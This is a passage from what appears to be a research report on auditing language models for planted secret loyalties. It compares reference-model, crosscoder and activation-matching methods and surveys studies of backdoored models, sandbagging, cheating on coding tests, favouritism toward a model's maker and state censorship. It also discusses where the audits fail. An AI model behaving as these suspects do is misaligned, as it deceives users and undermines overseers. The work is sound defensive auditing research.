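Auditors need to choose comparison names with some care, because a loyalty can spill over to people who resemble the principal. Lamerton and Roger trained one version of the model without any examples of when not to show the loyalty, and it encouraged extreme acts on behalf of other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations. The rate ranged from 9 of 17 conversations for one politician to none of 11 for another, and was generally highest for those politically similar to the principal. An auditor who compared a politician only with close allies would therefore subtract part of the loyalty along with the innocent difference. The models trained with counterexamples showed almost no spillover, but an auditor can't know which kind the suspect model is, and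 so would do better to include some politically distant names as well as similar ones.

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular principal has to search for one. Lamerton and Roger suggest trying every plausible principal with every plausible activating circumstance, using about 20 conversations per combination. For 200 principals and ten circumstances, that is 40,000 conversations. They consider searching even a moderately broad range prohibitive and recommend starting with the most likely candidates. But 40,000 conversations require far less computing than pretraining even one more clean model of any size, so an auditor with a fixed budget should probably use it to try more principals and questions before training replicas.

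## How can a suspect be compared with a model it does not descend from?

Most model-diffing methods are designed to compare a fine-tuned model with its base. An outside reference model started from different random weights, was trained on different text, and may differ in size and architecture. With such a reference, some methods fail outright and others give results that are hard to interpret, but comparing the two models' answers works much as it does for a fine-tuned model and its base.

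### What is lost without a common ancestor

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's fails most clearly. It requires matching architectures, and even if two unrelated models share one, the difference will mostly reflect how training happened to arrange the units in each.

Averaging activation differences fails for a similar reason. Julian Minder and colleagues' Activation Difference Lens runs a fine-tuned model and its base on the same ordinary text, subtracts the base's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averages the differences. Adding that average to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generates text pushes the output towards the subject of its fine-tuning. The method assumes that both models lay out their activations in the same way. Unrelated models don't, and they may not even have the same number of activations per token. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison,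 GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had 2,880 per token, while an 8B DeepSeek model had 4,096.

Diff Mining avoids this problem because it compares the scores that the models give to possible next tokens, and "cake" is the same token whatever its position in the vocabulary. Kocher and colleagues made the fine-tuning harder to detect by diluting its data with up to twice as much ordinary text, and Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every dilution. The two models can have different architectures, but they must share a tokenizer, and unrelated models often don't.

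Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use output probabilities to make a fine-tuned model recite what it learned. They give it an almost empty opening, such as "The", and weight each possible next token by

(1 + β) log *p*_fine-tuned − β log *p*_base,

where *p* is the token's probability and β, normally 1, sets how much to exaggerate the difference. Suppose an ordinary word has probability 0.2 in both models, while an unusual name has 0.03 in the fine-tuned model and 0.001 in the base. With β = 1, the formula amounts to squaring the first probability and dividing by the second. That gives 0.2 for the ordinary word and 0.9 for the name, so the model now prefers the name. In 16 of 20 combinations of model and planted facts, the method recovered specific details such as names and numbers. The Activation Difference Lens mostly recovered only the general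 topic.

Both methods work best when the two models differ in few ways, and even then the clearest difference can be accidental. Brzozowski and colleagues' fine-tuned models kept mentioning an invented expert, Dr Elena Rodriguez. The Claude model that wrote their training documents had reused her across unrelated subjects, from cake baking to Roman concrete. Models from different developers will differ in many such habits, as well as in formatting, languages and knowledge. An auditor could easily miss a loyalty to one person among so many differences. Nobody appears to have tried either method on unrelated models.

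Activations from unrelated models can still be compared by translating between them with a crosscoder, a small network that learns to describe both models' activations with a single list of features. Jiralerspong and Bricken's version works on models with no common ancestor. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to fine-tuned models by also training the network on the direct difference between the two sets of activations, which again requires a common layout.

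| Method | What the auditor needs from the suspect | Will an unrelated reference do? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting weights | Weights | No |
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations, and the ability to change them | No |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Activations | No |
| Diff Mining | Scores for every possible next token | Only with the same tokenizer, and untested |
| Brzozowski and colleagues' decoding method | The same scores, without the usual chat format | Only with the same tokenizer, and untested |
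| Crosscoder with dedicated features | Activations | Yes |
| Comparing answers | Ordinary conversations | Yes |

For a closed model that the auditor can reach only through a chat window, the last row is the only option.

### Comparing answers across developers

The auditor can swap names in the questions to both models, as before, and subtract twice:

(suspect on principal − suspect on others) − (reference on principal − reference on others).

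An outside reference model may have its own bias, however. Suppose an auditor suspects that Acme's chatbot goes easy on Acme. The auditor asks three models about scandals at Acme and at a rival, Birch, and scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how leniently it treats the company. The scores here are invented.

| | Scandals at Acme | Scandals at Birch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme's model | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
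| A university's open model | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Birch's model | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

Acme's model favours Acme by 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 when compared with the university's model, and by 0.20 − (−0.15) = 0.35 when compared with Birch's. More than half of the 0.35 comes from Birch's model, which is biased towards Birch and against Acme, so an auditor who used it as the reference would blame Acme for Birch's bias.

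An auditor should therefore avoid using the reference model's developer as a comparison name, and prefer references whose developers don't compete with the principal. It helps that universities and non-profits make most fully open models, but an auditor looking for loyalty to the United Arab Emirates government shouldn't rely on K2 Horizon.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, ran a test like this with seven companies' models as references for one another. They collected 206 damaging news stories about the companies, registered their analysis plan in advance, and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss the stories in response to 25 different prompts. They estimated how much more favourably each company's models treated their own maker, on a scale where 1 would mean a model was entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to the rest. xAI's models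 scored 0.15. They found strong evidence of favouritism (p < 0.00001) for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and none for Alibaba, Meta and Google.

One of the stories was about Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions. The later Grok 4.3 called the episode a "transient reasoning quirk" and advised the reader to change nothing, in an answer that Finke and Casper picked out as especially favourable.

The comparison covers seven companies, so one rival's bias distorts only a small part of it. However, Google's Gemini helped select the stories, so a loyalty in Gemini could have affected which Google scandals made the list. Finke and Casper leave open whether the companies intended the favouritism, caused it by accident, or trained models that developed it on their own.

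A model can also favour its maker when the user mentions the company only in passing. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user says they might invest in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. The GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. OpenAI's models had looked biased in Finke and Casper's test but looked neutral in this one, so an auditor who used only one kind of question could have reached either conclusion.

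Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, because they developed most of the tests by trying them on Claude first. Similarly, if an auditor rewrites questions until the suspect gives a damning answer, then puts the final version to the references once, the suspect will look worse than it should. One remedy is to write new questions for the final comparison and not look at any model's answers until the set is complete.

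Some tests have a known right answer, so the auditor depends less on a reference. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to grade a batch of texts labelled as the work of different models. One model had written all the texts, so the labels should have made no difference. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher marks to texts labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of texts.

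### When the principal is a state

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, also published a comparison of this kind. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading CCP talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. DeepSeek V3.1 therefore exceeded the American rate by two or three percentage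 points in English and by nine or ten in Chinese.

CAISI calculated only the difference between models. NIST's summary reports no matching test of how often any of the models repeat misleading American narratives, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's models favour China in particular or readily repeat any government's narratives. The reference models were also all American, and the US commerce secretary presented the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". A Swiss model such as Apertus would have been a useful addition.

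CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a larger set of questions. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, but these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because the questions had changed. Auditors need to retest their reference models whenever the questions change. They can easily retest a model they have downloaded, but may be unable to retest a commercial model that its developer has withdrawn.

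Swapping names can also remove what the auditor is looking for. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, describes asking four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and entities. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon moved on to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. On sensitive topics, it switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. Whether the models switched depended on the topic of the question rather than the country.

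Subtracting the scores for answers about Australia from those for answers about China would therefore remove much of the favouritism, while comparing the suspect with a reference on the Australian question alone would keep it. The auditor should look at all four scores in the double subtraction as well as the final result. CEIAS tested no model from outside China, so its figures have no reference rate to subtract, although few other models would probably mention the Chinese Communist Party in an answer about Australia.

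In the CEIAS experiment, the rate of substantial Chinese messaging on the ten most sensitive topics rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin, so an audit that compares answers only in English could miss most of it. The experiment also accessed the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies. Some of these may add their own instructions, so an auditor comparing answers obtained this way can't be sure whether a preference comes from the model or its host.

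Lamerton and Roger's audits showed that comparing answers works only if the auditor already suspects somebody. An auditor can use a crosscoder without a prior suspicion, but needs access to the suspect model's activations.

### How a crosscoder works

A model's activations at one token are a list of several thousand numbers, which is hard to interpret directly. Researchers therefore try to describe the list as a sparse sum of features, meaning that only a few features are active at a time. Each feature is a pattern that ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as legal language or hiking trails. For two 8B models, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a dictionary of 131,072 features. On average, 200 were active at each token.

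A crosscoder gives every feature two patterns, one for each model, so that the same feature can describe both. Training it takes five steps:

1. Run both models over the same text and record the activations from a middle layer. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs, half from web pages and half from people's conversations with chatbots.
2. Match the tokens. One model may read "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". The program extends the shorter piece until the text agrees, then takes the activations at the last token on each side, where each model has read the whole of "1989".
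3. Turn each pair of activations into one list of feature strengths, and set all but the strongest to zero.
4. Rebuild each model's activations from the active features.
5. Measure the error in both reconstructions, adjust the patterns to reduce it, and repeat.

The matching succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Most failures involved unusual characters, such as emoji or curly quotation marks.

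In an ordinary crosscoder, a feature belongs mainly to model A if its pattern is large in A and small in B. The usual measure is

*R* = ‖*d*_A‖ ÷ (‖*d*_A‖ + ‖*d*_B‖),

where ‖*d*_A‖ and ‖*d*_B‖ are the sizes of the feature's two patterns. A value of 0.5 means that the feature is equally strong in both models, and 1 means that only A has it. But the training favours shared features. A feature that lowers the error by 1 in each model saves 2 in total, so a feature that serves only one model has to lower that model's error by 2 to be worth as much. The differences that an auditor wants are at a disadvantage from the start.

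Jiralerspong and Bricken's solution was to reserve places for them. In their main version, 5% of the features can describe only model A, another 5% can describe only model B, and the remaining 90% are shared. The training minimises the loss

‖*x*_A − *x̂*_A‖² + ‖*x*_B − *x̂*_B‖² + 0.03 × *L*_aux,

added up over all the tokens. Here *x*_A is the list of model A's activations and *x̂*_A is the reconstruction, which uses only the shared features and those reserved for A. The terms for B work the same way. *L*_aux is a correction that brings features back into use if they have stopped responding to anything. Because a feature reserved for A plays no part in rebuilding B, the training has no reason to turn it into a shared one.

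A reserved feature isn't necessarily unique to its model, because the crosscoder might have put something common to both in a reserved place. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore gave features an exclusivity score that doesn't depend on the crosscoder's own matching:

1. Train a separate linear map that translates one model's activations into the other's.
2. Add the feature to its own model's activations while that model answers open questions such as "What's on your mind?", and add the translated feature to the other model in the same way. Researchers call this steering.
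3. Have Claude 4.1 Opus rate how similar the two effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
4. Subtract the rating from 6.

One feature made Llama write about floating islands, while its translation only made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The similarity was 1, so the feature got the maximum exclusivity score of 5. Another feature made both models dwell on the word "problem" and got an exclusivity score of 1. A high score can also mean that the linear map translated the feature badly, so it is evidence of exclusivity but not proof.

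### What the crosscoders found

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested their crosscoder on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. They generated 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Two simulated models each had 51 concepts that the other lacked, and they shared the rest. To imitate a different internal layout, Jiralerspong and Bricken applied a random linear transformation to the second model's concepts. Their crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than two earlier designs did, especially when it had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the case with real models. It also usually raised more false alarms. They consider that a good trade-off for an audit, because an auditor can check a false alarm but not a feature that never appears. The test favored the method in one respect, because a crosscoder can undo a linear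 transformation, and real models may differ in less orderly ways.

The main test on real models compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. One of the features reserved for Qwen, which Jiralerspong and Bricken call CCP alignment, responded to text about human rights and political dissent in China. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square. When they strengthened the feature, Qwen produced something like official propaganda, and when they suppressed it, Qwen gave a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned balanced answers about the United States into claims of American superiority. Across 30 prompts for each feature, steering changed the answers strongly in the feature's own model and hardly at all in the other.

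The result also depended on the training run. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained six crosscoders on this pair. One was ordinary, and the other five reserved a share of their features for each model. That share was 1% in one crosscoder, 3% in another, and 5% in three that differed only in their seeds.

| Feature | Ordinary | 1% | 3% | 5% (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment (Qwen) | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
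| American exceptionalism (Llama) | No | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Status of Taiwan (Qwen) | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Status of Hong Kong (Qwen) | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |

The CCP feature appeared in every run, and the American one in four of the five runs with reserved features. Because a single run can miss a feature, an auditor should train several crosscoders. If each run independently has a two-in-three chance of finding a feature, three runs will all miss it only about 4% of the time.

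A second comparison, of GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, revealed a feature nobody had looked for, which controls whether GPT-OSS-20B refuses requests on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Another feature made the model say it was ChatGPT. In the DeepSeek model, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a second CCP alignment feature, which they describe as a replication. This is weak confirmation because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B, as its name indicates.

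The copyright feature is the best evidence that a crosscoder can reveal a difference the auditor did not suspect. Jiralerspong and Bricken already expected the political features from earlier research, so they knew what to look for in the list.

### From an exclusive feature to a loyalty

The list is very long. These are the counts for one of the 5% crosscoders on Llama and Qwen.

| | Qwen only | Llama only |
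|---|---|---|
| Features reserved | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active, with an explanation that fits | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude as worth studying | 251 | 351 |

Most exclusive features reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour. A random sample of those with the maximum exclusivity score included features for hiking trails, leap years and a web programming tool. Even the flagged features mostly concerned violence, sex or hacking, and many had a close match on the other model's list. For example, each model had its own feature for hacking instructions. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that the two models do the same thing through different internal mechanisms. An exclusive feature means that one model represents something in a way the other doesn't, but the other may still have the same knowledge and behaviour.

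A search for loyalties would also require changes to the flagging step. Claude's instructions were to look for harmful content, including prejudice, censorship and manipulation, and did not mention favouritism towards a company or an executive. Claude could easily have dismissed a feature for warm language about a chief executive as harmless.

Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where a feature came from, and a crosscoder cannot show that anyone planted it. For CCP alignment there is outside evidence, since Chinese rules require developers to keep their chatbots' answers within approved political limits. CEIAS describes a set of 2,000 test questions that developers must submit before a public launch. The American exceptionalism feature might result only from the amount of American text on the web. The crosscoder found both features in the same way, so an auditor would need other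 evidence to tell whether either was deliberate.

A more serious problem is that the method may not detect a secret loyalty at all. CCP alignment affects answers on many topics, but a loyalty to one person might affect very few answers, so a feature for it would hardly reduce the reconstruction error and the crosscoder might not learn one. Kassem and colleagues report that existing crosscoders, including the kind with reserved features, consistently miss the features behind narrow fine-tuning for this reason. They compared fine-tuned models with their own base models. The problem is probably worse with an unrelated reference, because the reserved features must also represent all the ordinary differences between two developers' models, which leaves less room for a small planted one. Adding a lot of text about suspected principals to the crosscoder's training data should help, but then the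 auditor again needs a list of suspects.

### With a fully open reference

All four models in these comparisons were open-weight, and no published crosscoder comparison appears to use a fully open model as the reference. None of Finke and Casper's seven companies develops a fully open model.

With a fully open reference, the auditor could search its training data to help explain a difference in features, as with a difference in answers. For example, if the suspect has a feature for praising a company and Olmo 3 has none despite being trained on thousands of articles about that company, ordinary exposure to such articles is less likely to explain the suspect's feature.

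Fully open models would also allow two experiments that the method needs. First, auditors could establish a null distribution by training crosscoders on pairs of clean models from different developers, such as Olmo and Apertus, and counting the suspicious-looking features that appear. Second, they could plant a loyalty in one model of such a pair and test whether the crosscoder detects it. The computing is modest. For each pair, Jiralerspong and Bricken spent about 24 hours collecting activations on three H100 processors, and training each crosscoder took about another 24 hours on one. Explaining the features took roughly 500,000 requests to Claude for each experiment.

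## Can an auditor turn a public model into the missing reference?

A crosscoder has to describe every difference between two developers' models, and a narrow loyalty easily gets lost among them. An auditor with the suspect model's weights can instead try to remove the ordinary differences first, by training a public model until its activations nearly match the suspect's on everyday prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues call this activation-matched fine-tuning. They tested it on backdoors, censorship and other hidden behaviours, but not on a secret loyalty.

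### Training the copy

1. Choose a public model as the anchor, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations after every layer. Haselhorst and colleagues took the prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
3. Train a copy of the anchor, adjusting all its weights, until its activations on those prompts match the recorded ones.
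4. Run the suspect and the copy on a large set of new prompts, and rank the prompts by how much the two still differ.

Step 3 looks for the weights that minimise

(1 ÷ *N*) × Σ_*x* Σ_*k* ‖*c*_*k*(*x*) − *s*_*k*(*x*)‖²,

where *N* is the number of prompts, and *c*_*k*(*x*) and *s*_*k*(*x*) are the copy's and the suspect's activations after layer *k* on prompt *x*. Activations grow larger in the deeper layers, which would otherwise dominate the sum. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore divide each layer's term by the squared size of the suspect's activations there. They also found that matching every token of the prompt works slightly better than matching only the last.

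For step 4 they recommend a cosine score, which ignores the size of the activations and compares only their direction:

score(*x*) = Σ_*k* [1 − *c*_*k*(*x*) · *s*_*k*(*x*) ÷ (‖*c*_*k*(*x*)‖ ‖*s*_*k*(*x*)‖)].

A layer adds 0 if the two lists of numbers point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The score uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the suspect model has generated anything. The auditor therefore doesn't have to provoke the behaviour or recognise it in an answer, which is where the questioning techniques in Lamerton and Roger's audits failed.

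The method depends on the hidden behaviour being rare. Someone who plants a backdoor wants it to stay inactive in ordinary use, so 10,000 ordinary prompts will correct the copy's everyday computation thousands of times but provide almost no information about the backdoor. Here is an invented model with one layer and two activations, the second of which reflects the hidden behaviour.

| Prompt | Suspect | Matched copy | Cosine score |
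|---|---|---|---|
| A cake recipe | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 0 |
| Something close to the trigger | (4, 3) | (4, 0) | 0.2 |
| The trigger | (3, 4) | (3, 0) | 0.4 |

If the anchor had computed (4, 3) for the cake recipe before training, that prompt would also have scored 0.2, and the auditor could not have told an innocent difference from a near miss.

The middle row matters most in practice, because an auditor is much more likely to try a prompt close to the trigger than the trigger itself. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to quote the villain Voldemort when users gushed about Harry Potter, but not when they only mentioned the books. The model has to distinguish the two cases, and this extra computation shows in its activations even when it answers normally. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group of prompts (z = 6.06).

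### Can the copy learn the hidden behaviour anyway?

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) gives some independent support for the idea that a copy does not inherit dormant behaviour. It studied models that had stopped showing an unwanted ability but still had it. Training another model to imitate them passed on the behaviour they displayed but not the hidden ability.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes, however, that subliminal learning can pass on backdoors as well as preferences for animals, and an anchor from the suspect's own family is the kind of student most at risk. Training all of the student's weights, as activation matching does, weakens the effect but may not prevent it. Nief and colleagues found that an inherited preference mostly disappeared when the instructions at the start of a test conversation differed from those used in training. That offers little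 protection here, because an auditor would naturally use the same chat format to match and score the models.

All of those subliminal learning experiments trained the student on text the teacher generated. Activation matching uses a much richer signal, because it copies thousands of internal numbers at every layer. It has failed at least once. In *AMF*, the page for a smaller Harry Potter model with 1.5 billion parameters, Haselhorst reports that the matched copy learned the backdoor too. He suggests two reasons. The smaller model has fewer layers, so the matching may have constrained the copy more tightly, or the backdoor may have misfired on ordinary prompts so often that the copy learned it from them. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have no direct way to notice this failure.

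### Twelve suspects and their anchors

For the main tests, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten ordinary requests without being told that any backdoor existed. Haselhorst and colleagues also specified a few groups close to a trigger, reasoning that any large collection would contain something similar. Claude then rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

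The main measure of success was how high the relevant groups ranked. nDCG, a common ranking score, divides each group's relevance by the logarithm of its rank, adds up the results, and divides the total by the total for a perfect ranking. In its usual form, a suspect with a single relevant group scores 1 if that group comes first, 0.63 if it comes second and 0.29 if it comes tenth.

The anchors, which the appendices partly identify, matter as much as the scores. In the table, "jailbreak" means the model complies with requests it would normally refuse. Both result columns use the cosine score, and the last column is for prompts that trigger the behaviour or, for censorship, prompts on the sensitive topics.

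| Hidden behaviour | Anchor | Ranking score (chance) | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for Harry Potter obsessives | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the suspect's parent | 0.78 (0.18) | 204.3 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | The same parent | 0.73 (0.28) | 10.4 |
| Romantic advances to distressed users | The same parent | 0.75 (0.28) | 7.7 |
| Left-leaning policy views for federal staff | The same parent | 0.62 (0.31) | 7.0 |
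| Sleeper agent: hostile text after a fixed string | Same family | 0.40 (0.17) | 14.9 |
| BEEAR-5: jailbreak between two lines of Shakespeare | Same family | 0.48 (0.20) | 205.1 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 3: jailbreak after a secret suffix | Llama 2's instruction model, which shares the suspect's base | 0.85 (0.31) | 64.6 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 5: the same with another suffix | The same Llama 2 model | 0.80 (0.31) | 95.1 |
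| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 base | 0.30 (0.16) | 5.0 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek | Same family | 0.22 (0.16) | 0.85 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice questions (Gemma 2) | Same family | 0.87 (0.17) | 26.3 |
| Cheating on coding tests (Olmo 3) | Same family | 1.00 (0.14) | 22.5 |

The paper describes those five anchors only as "same family." The hosting page for the Harry Potter copy, Featherless' *AMF harrypotter 7b 10k align*, confirms that the copy started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and was trained on 10,000 WildChat samples.

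The eight backdoored models, in the first eight rows, scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while a random order scored 0.16 to 0.31. The z-scores are more striking, but they depend on trigger prompts that a real auditor would not have. The auditor would instead have to recognise a pattern in the groups near the top of the ranking.

Chance results can make the trigger hard to identify. The scores of the 518 groups roughly followed a bell curve, so luck alone would put one or two groups above 2.7 and give about even odds of at least one above 3. The model with views on redistribution revealed them only if the user both claimed a federal job and asked for a policy position. Its high-ranking groups included questions about education policy (3.14) and users claiming to be civil rights lawyers (3.01). These groups reflect the two halves of the trigger, but an auditor who didn't already know the answer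 could have taken either for a chance result. Repeating the matching with different ordinary prompts would help, since high scores due to chance should shift to other groups and real ones should stay.

These suspects may also be easier to catch than a real one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject leaves clear signs of that subject in its activations, and that mixing in pretraining data removes most of these signs. Haselhorst and colleagues mixed their backdoor data with nine times as much ordinary instruction data, but they accept that behaviour trained into a model for an experiment may be easier to expose than behaviour that emerges naturally. In a preliminary test on one backdoor, they found that training the suspect to evade the method weakened the backdoor.

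The perfect score for the Olmo 3 suspect should also be given less weight. The model had learned to cheat on coding tests, and the method ranked the only relevant group of prompts first, those that reveal how an automatic grader works. But the model's developers had given it further training almost exclusively on graded coding tasks. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore caution that the method may have detected only the kind of task used in that training, whether or not the model had learned to cheat.

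### Censorship in models that people use

The two censorship tests come closest to testing for a loyalty in a released product, since nobody planted the behaviour for the experiment. They also gave the weakest results. Qwen2.5's sensitive topics about China had a cosine z-score of 5.01, although an appendix gives 3.60 for the same group. DeepSeek's had an unremarkable 0.85, and no relevant group reached its top ten. Plain distance, which also reflects the size of the activations, gave DeepSeek 1.76, just inside the top 5%.

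Haselhorst and colleagues trained Qwen2.5's base model to match the finished assistant. They did the same with Llama 2, where the China group scored below average. That suggests the difference came from something in Qwen's post-training rather than from post-training in general, but it doesn't show that anyone intended it. The comparison also used the developer's own base model, so it would understate any political tendencies already in that model.

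### Broad and narrow loyalties

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes loyalties by how often they become active, ranging from those that respond only to a narrow trigger to those that make the model assess every conversation for a chance to help its principal. Researchers have built the narrow kind, but it is not yet known whether current methods can produce the broad kind.

Activation matching works only for narrow loyalties. A loyalty that affects one conversation in a million would probably not appear among 10,000 ordinary prompts. One that affects one conversation in a thousand would appear about ten times, and one that affects every fifth conversation would appear about 2,000 times. In the last case, the copy would learn the loyalty along with everything else. In the invented example above, the copy's second number would rise with the suspect's, and the score would fall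 to zero.

Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this limit and put such behaviour outside the method's scope, adding that it would not be a stealthy backdoor anyway. But a loyalty can affect a model's behaviour often and still be stealthy. If a model chose slightly kinder words whenever its principal's industry came up, its users might never notice.

Keeping conversations about plausible principals in the matching prompts risks hiding the loyalty, because the copy could learn it from the suspect. An auditor could remove all of these conversations, but then the copy wouldn't learn the suspect's innocent opinions about those people either. It would keep the anchor's opinions, which would bring back the innocent difference, *a* − *b*, on the topics the auditor cares about, and prompts about those people would score high even for a clean suspect. Removing conversations about comparable people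 as well would at least make the comparison fair, since the auditor could then check whether the principal stands out among them.

A copy that has absorbed a broad loyalty may still be useful. It differs from the untouched anchor partly because of that loyalty, and the two share an ancestor, so the auditor could use methods that fail on unrelated models to compare their weights or outputs. But the copy would also have absorbed everything else that distinguishes the suspect from the anchor, so the loyalty might be no easier to find than by comparing the suspect and the anchor directly.

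Lamerton and Roger's models would be a natural test case for narrow loyalties. During training, they penalised any change in how the models responded to ordinary conversations from WildChat, which also supplies the matching prompts. On conversations held back from training, the models' predictions differed only slightly from the originals', by less than 0.006 nats per token on average. A copy matched on WildChat should therefore learn next to nothing about the loyalty. The models also had to refuse when the politician was the wrong one or the user didn't hold the right views, the sort of distinction that made near misses visible in the Harry Potter model. However, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that a narrow loyalty resting on a simple association with its trigger may leave fewer signs inside a model.

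The version that Lamerton and Roger trained without such refusals would make a useful second test case. It showed the loyalty in 22% of conversations that involved the right politician in the wrong circumstances, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary 7-billion-parameter version. Comparing the two would begin to show how broad a loyalty can become before the method fails to detect it.

### When the anchor is a stranger

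Every anchor in the main tests was related to its suspect. An auditor may not have a related model, because many closed developers publish none. A related model may also have inherited the same loyalty from a common base, and matching on ordinary prompts would not train the copy to lose it. A fully open anchor would be unrelated to most commercial suspects. The Olmo 3 test doesn't cover this case, because its suspect also belonged to the open family.

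In an appendix, Haselhorst and colleagues re-examined two of their Qwen backdoors, the sexist and the romantic one, with an unrelated model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, as the anchor. The models have different tokenizers and different numbers of activations per token (3,584 in Qwen and 4,096 in Llama), so the researchers also had to learn a linear map from one model's activations to the other's during training. They matched a single layer, about three-quarters of the way through each model.

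| | Anchor from the same family | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score, sexist replies (chance: 0.28) | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Ranking score, romantic advances (chance: 0.28) | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| z-score of trigger prompts, sexist replies | 10.4 | 3.0 |
| z-score of trigger prompts, romantic advances | 7.7 | 4.0 |

The trigger prompts still stood out, but the groups near them mostly fell in the ranking. For the romantic backdoor, the top ten no longer contained any relevant groups. Plain distance did somewhat better than the cosine score here, with ranking scores of 0.48 and 0.44. An auditor who already suspected the right behaviour could have confirmed it with this anchor, but one who didn't know what to look for would probably have missed it. Two backdoors and one anchor are also too few to show which unrelated models make good anchors.

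Unrelated models also disagree about what to refuse. For the SPY Lab models, the highest-ranked prompts were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other harmful activities. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the differences were too concentrated to have an innocent cause, but they have no formal way to separate tampering from differences in two developers' safety training. Their anchor at least shared a base with the suspect models. An auditor who uses an unrelated model to look for political loyalties should expect the same problem on prompts about elections, leaders and governments, because developers set different rules for those too.

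A convincing test would audit clean models as well as a loyal one. An auditor could take the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 as the anchor and match it separately to three models: Lamerton and Roger's loyal Qwen, the untouched Qwen it came from, and a control trained on the same conversations with ordinary answers. If prompts about the favoured politician rank well above those about comparable politicians for the loyal model only, the anchor works. If they do for all three, the method has only found a difference between Olmo and Qwen. Repeating the test with Apertus as the anchor would show whether the result depends on Olmo. Olmo 3 and the loyal models also come in a 32-billion-parameter size, which is much larger than any model Haselhorst and colleagues tried.

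That experiment would still not test a compromised base, the case in which an auditor most needs an outside anchor, because the untouched Qwen is clean and would work as the reference. To imitate a compromised base, the experimenter could fine-tune the loyal model a little further on harmless data, treat the result as the finished product, and use the loyal model as the developer's base. Matching from that base should find nothing. If matching from Olmo 3 found the politician, it would show that an unrelated open model can reveal a loyalty that matching from the developer's own base misses. The experiment would need little computing, since all of Haselhorst and colleagues' reported experiments together took only tens of GPU-hours.

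## How close can an outsider come to a closed developer's recipe?

An auditor can match a public model to a suspect's activations only with access to those activations, which the largest commercial developers rarely give outsiders. The alternative is to train a replica, which requires the developer's recipe or a good guess at it. Every wrong guess about something that affects favouritism adds to the innocent difference, *a* − *b*.

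### What closed developers disclose

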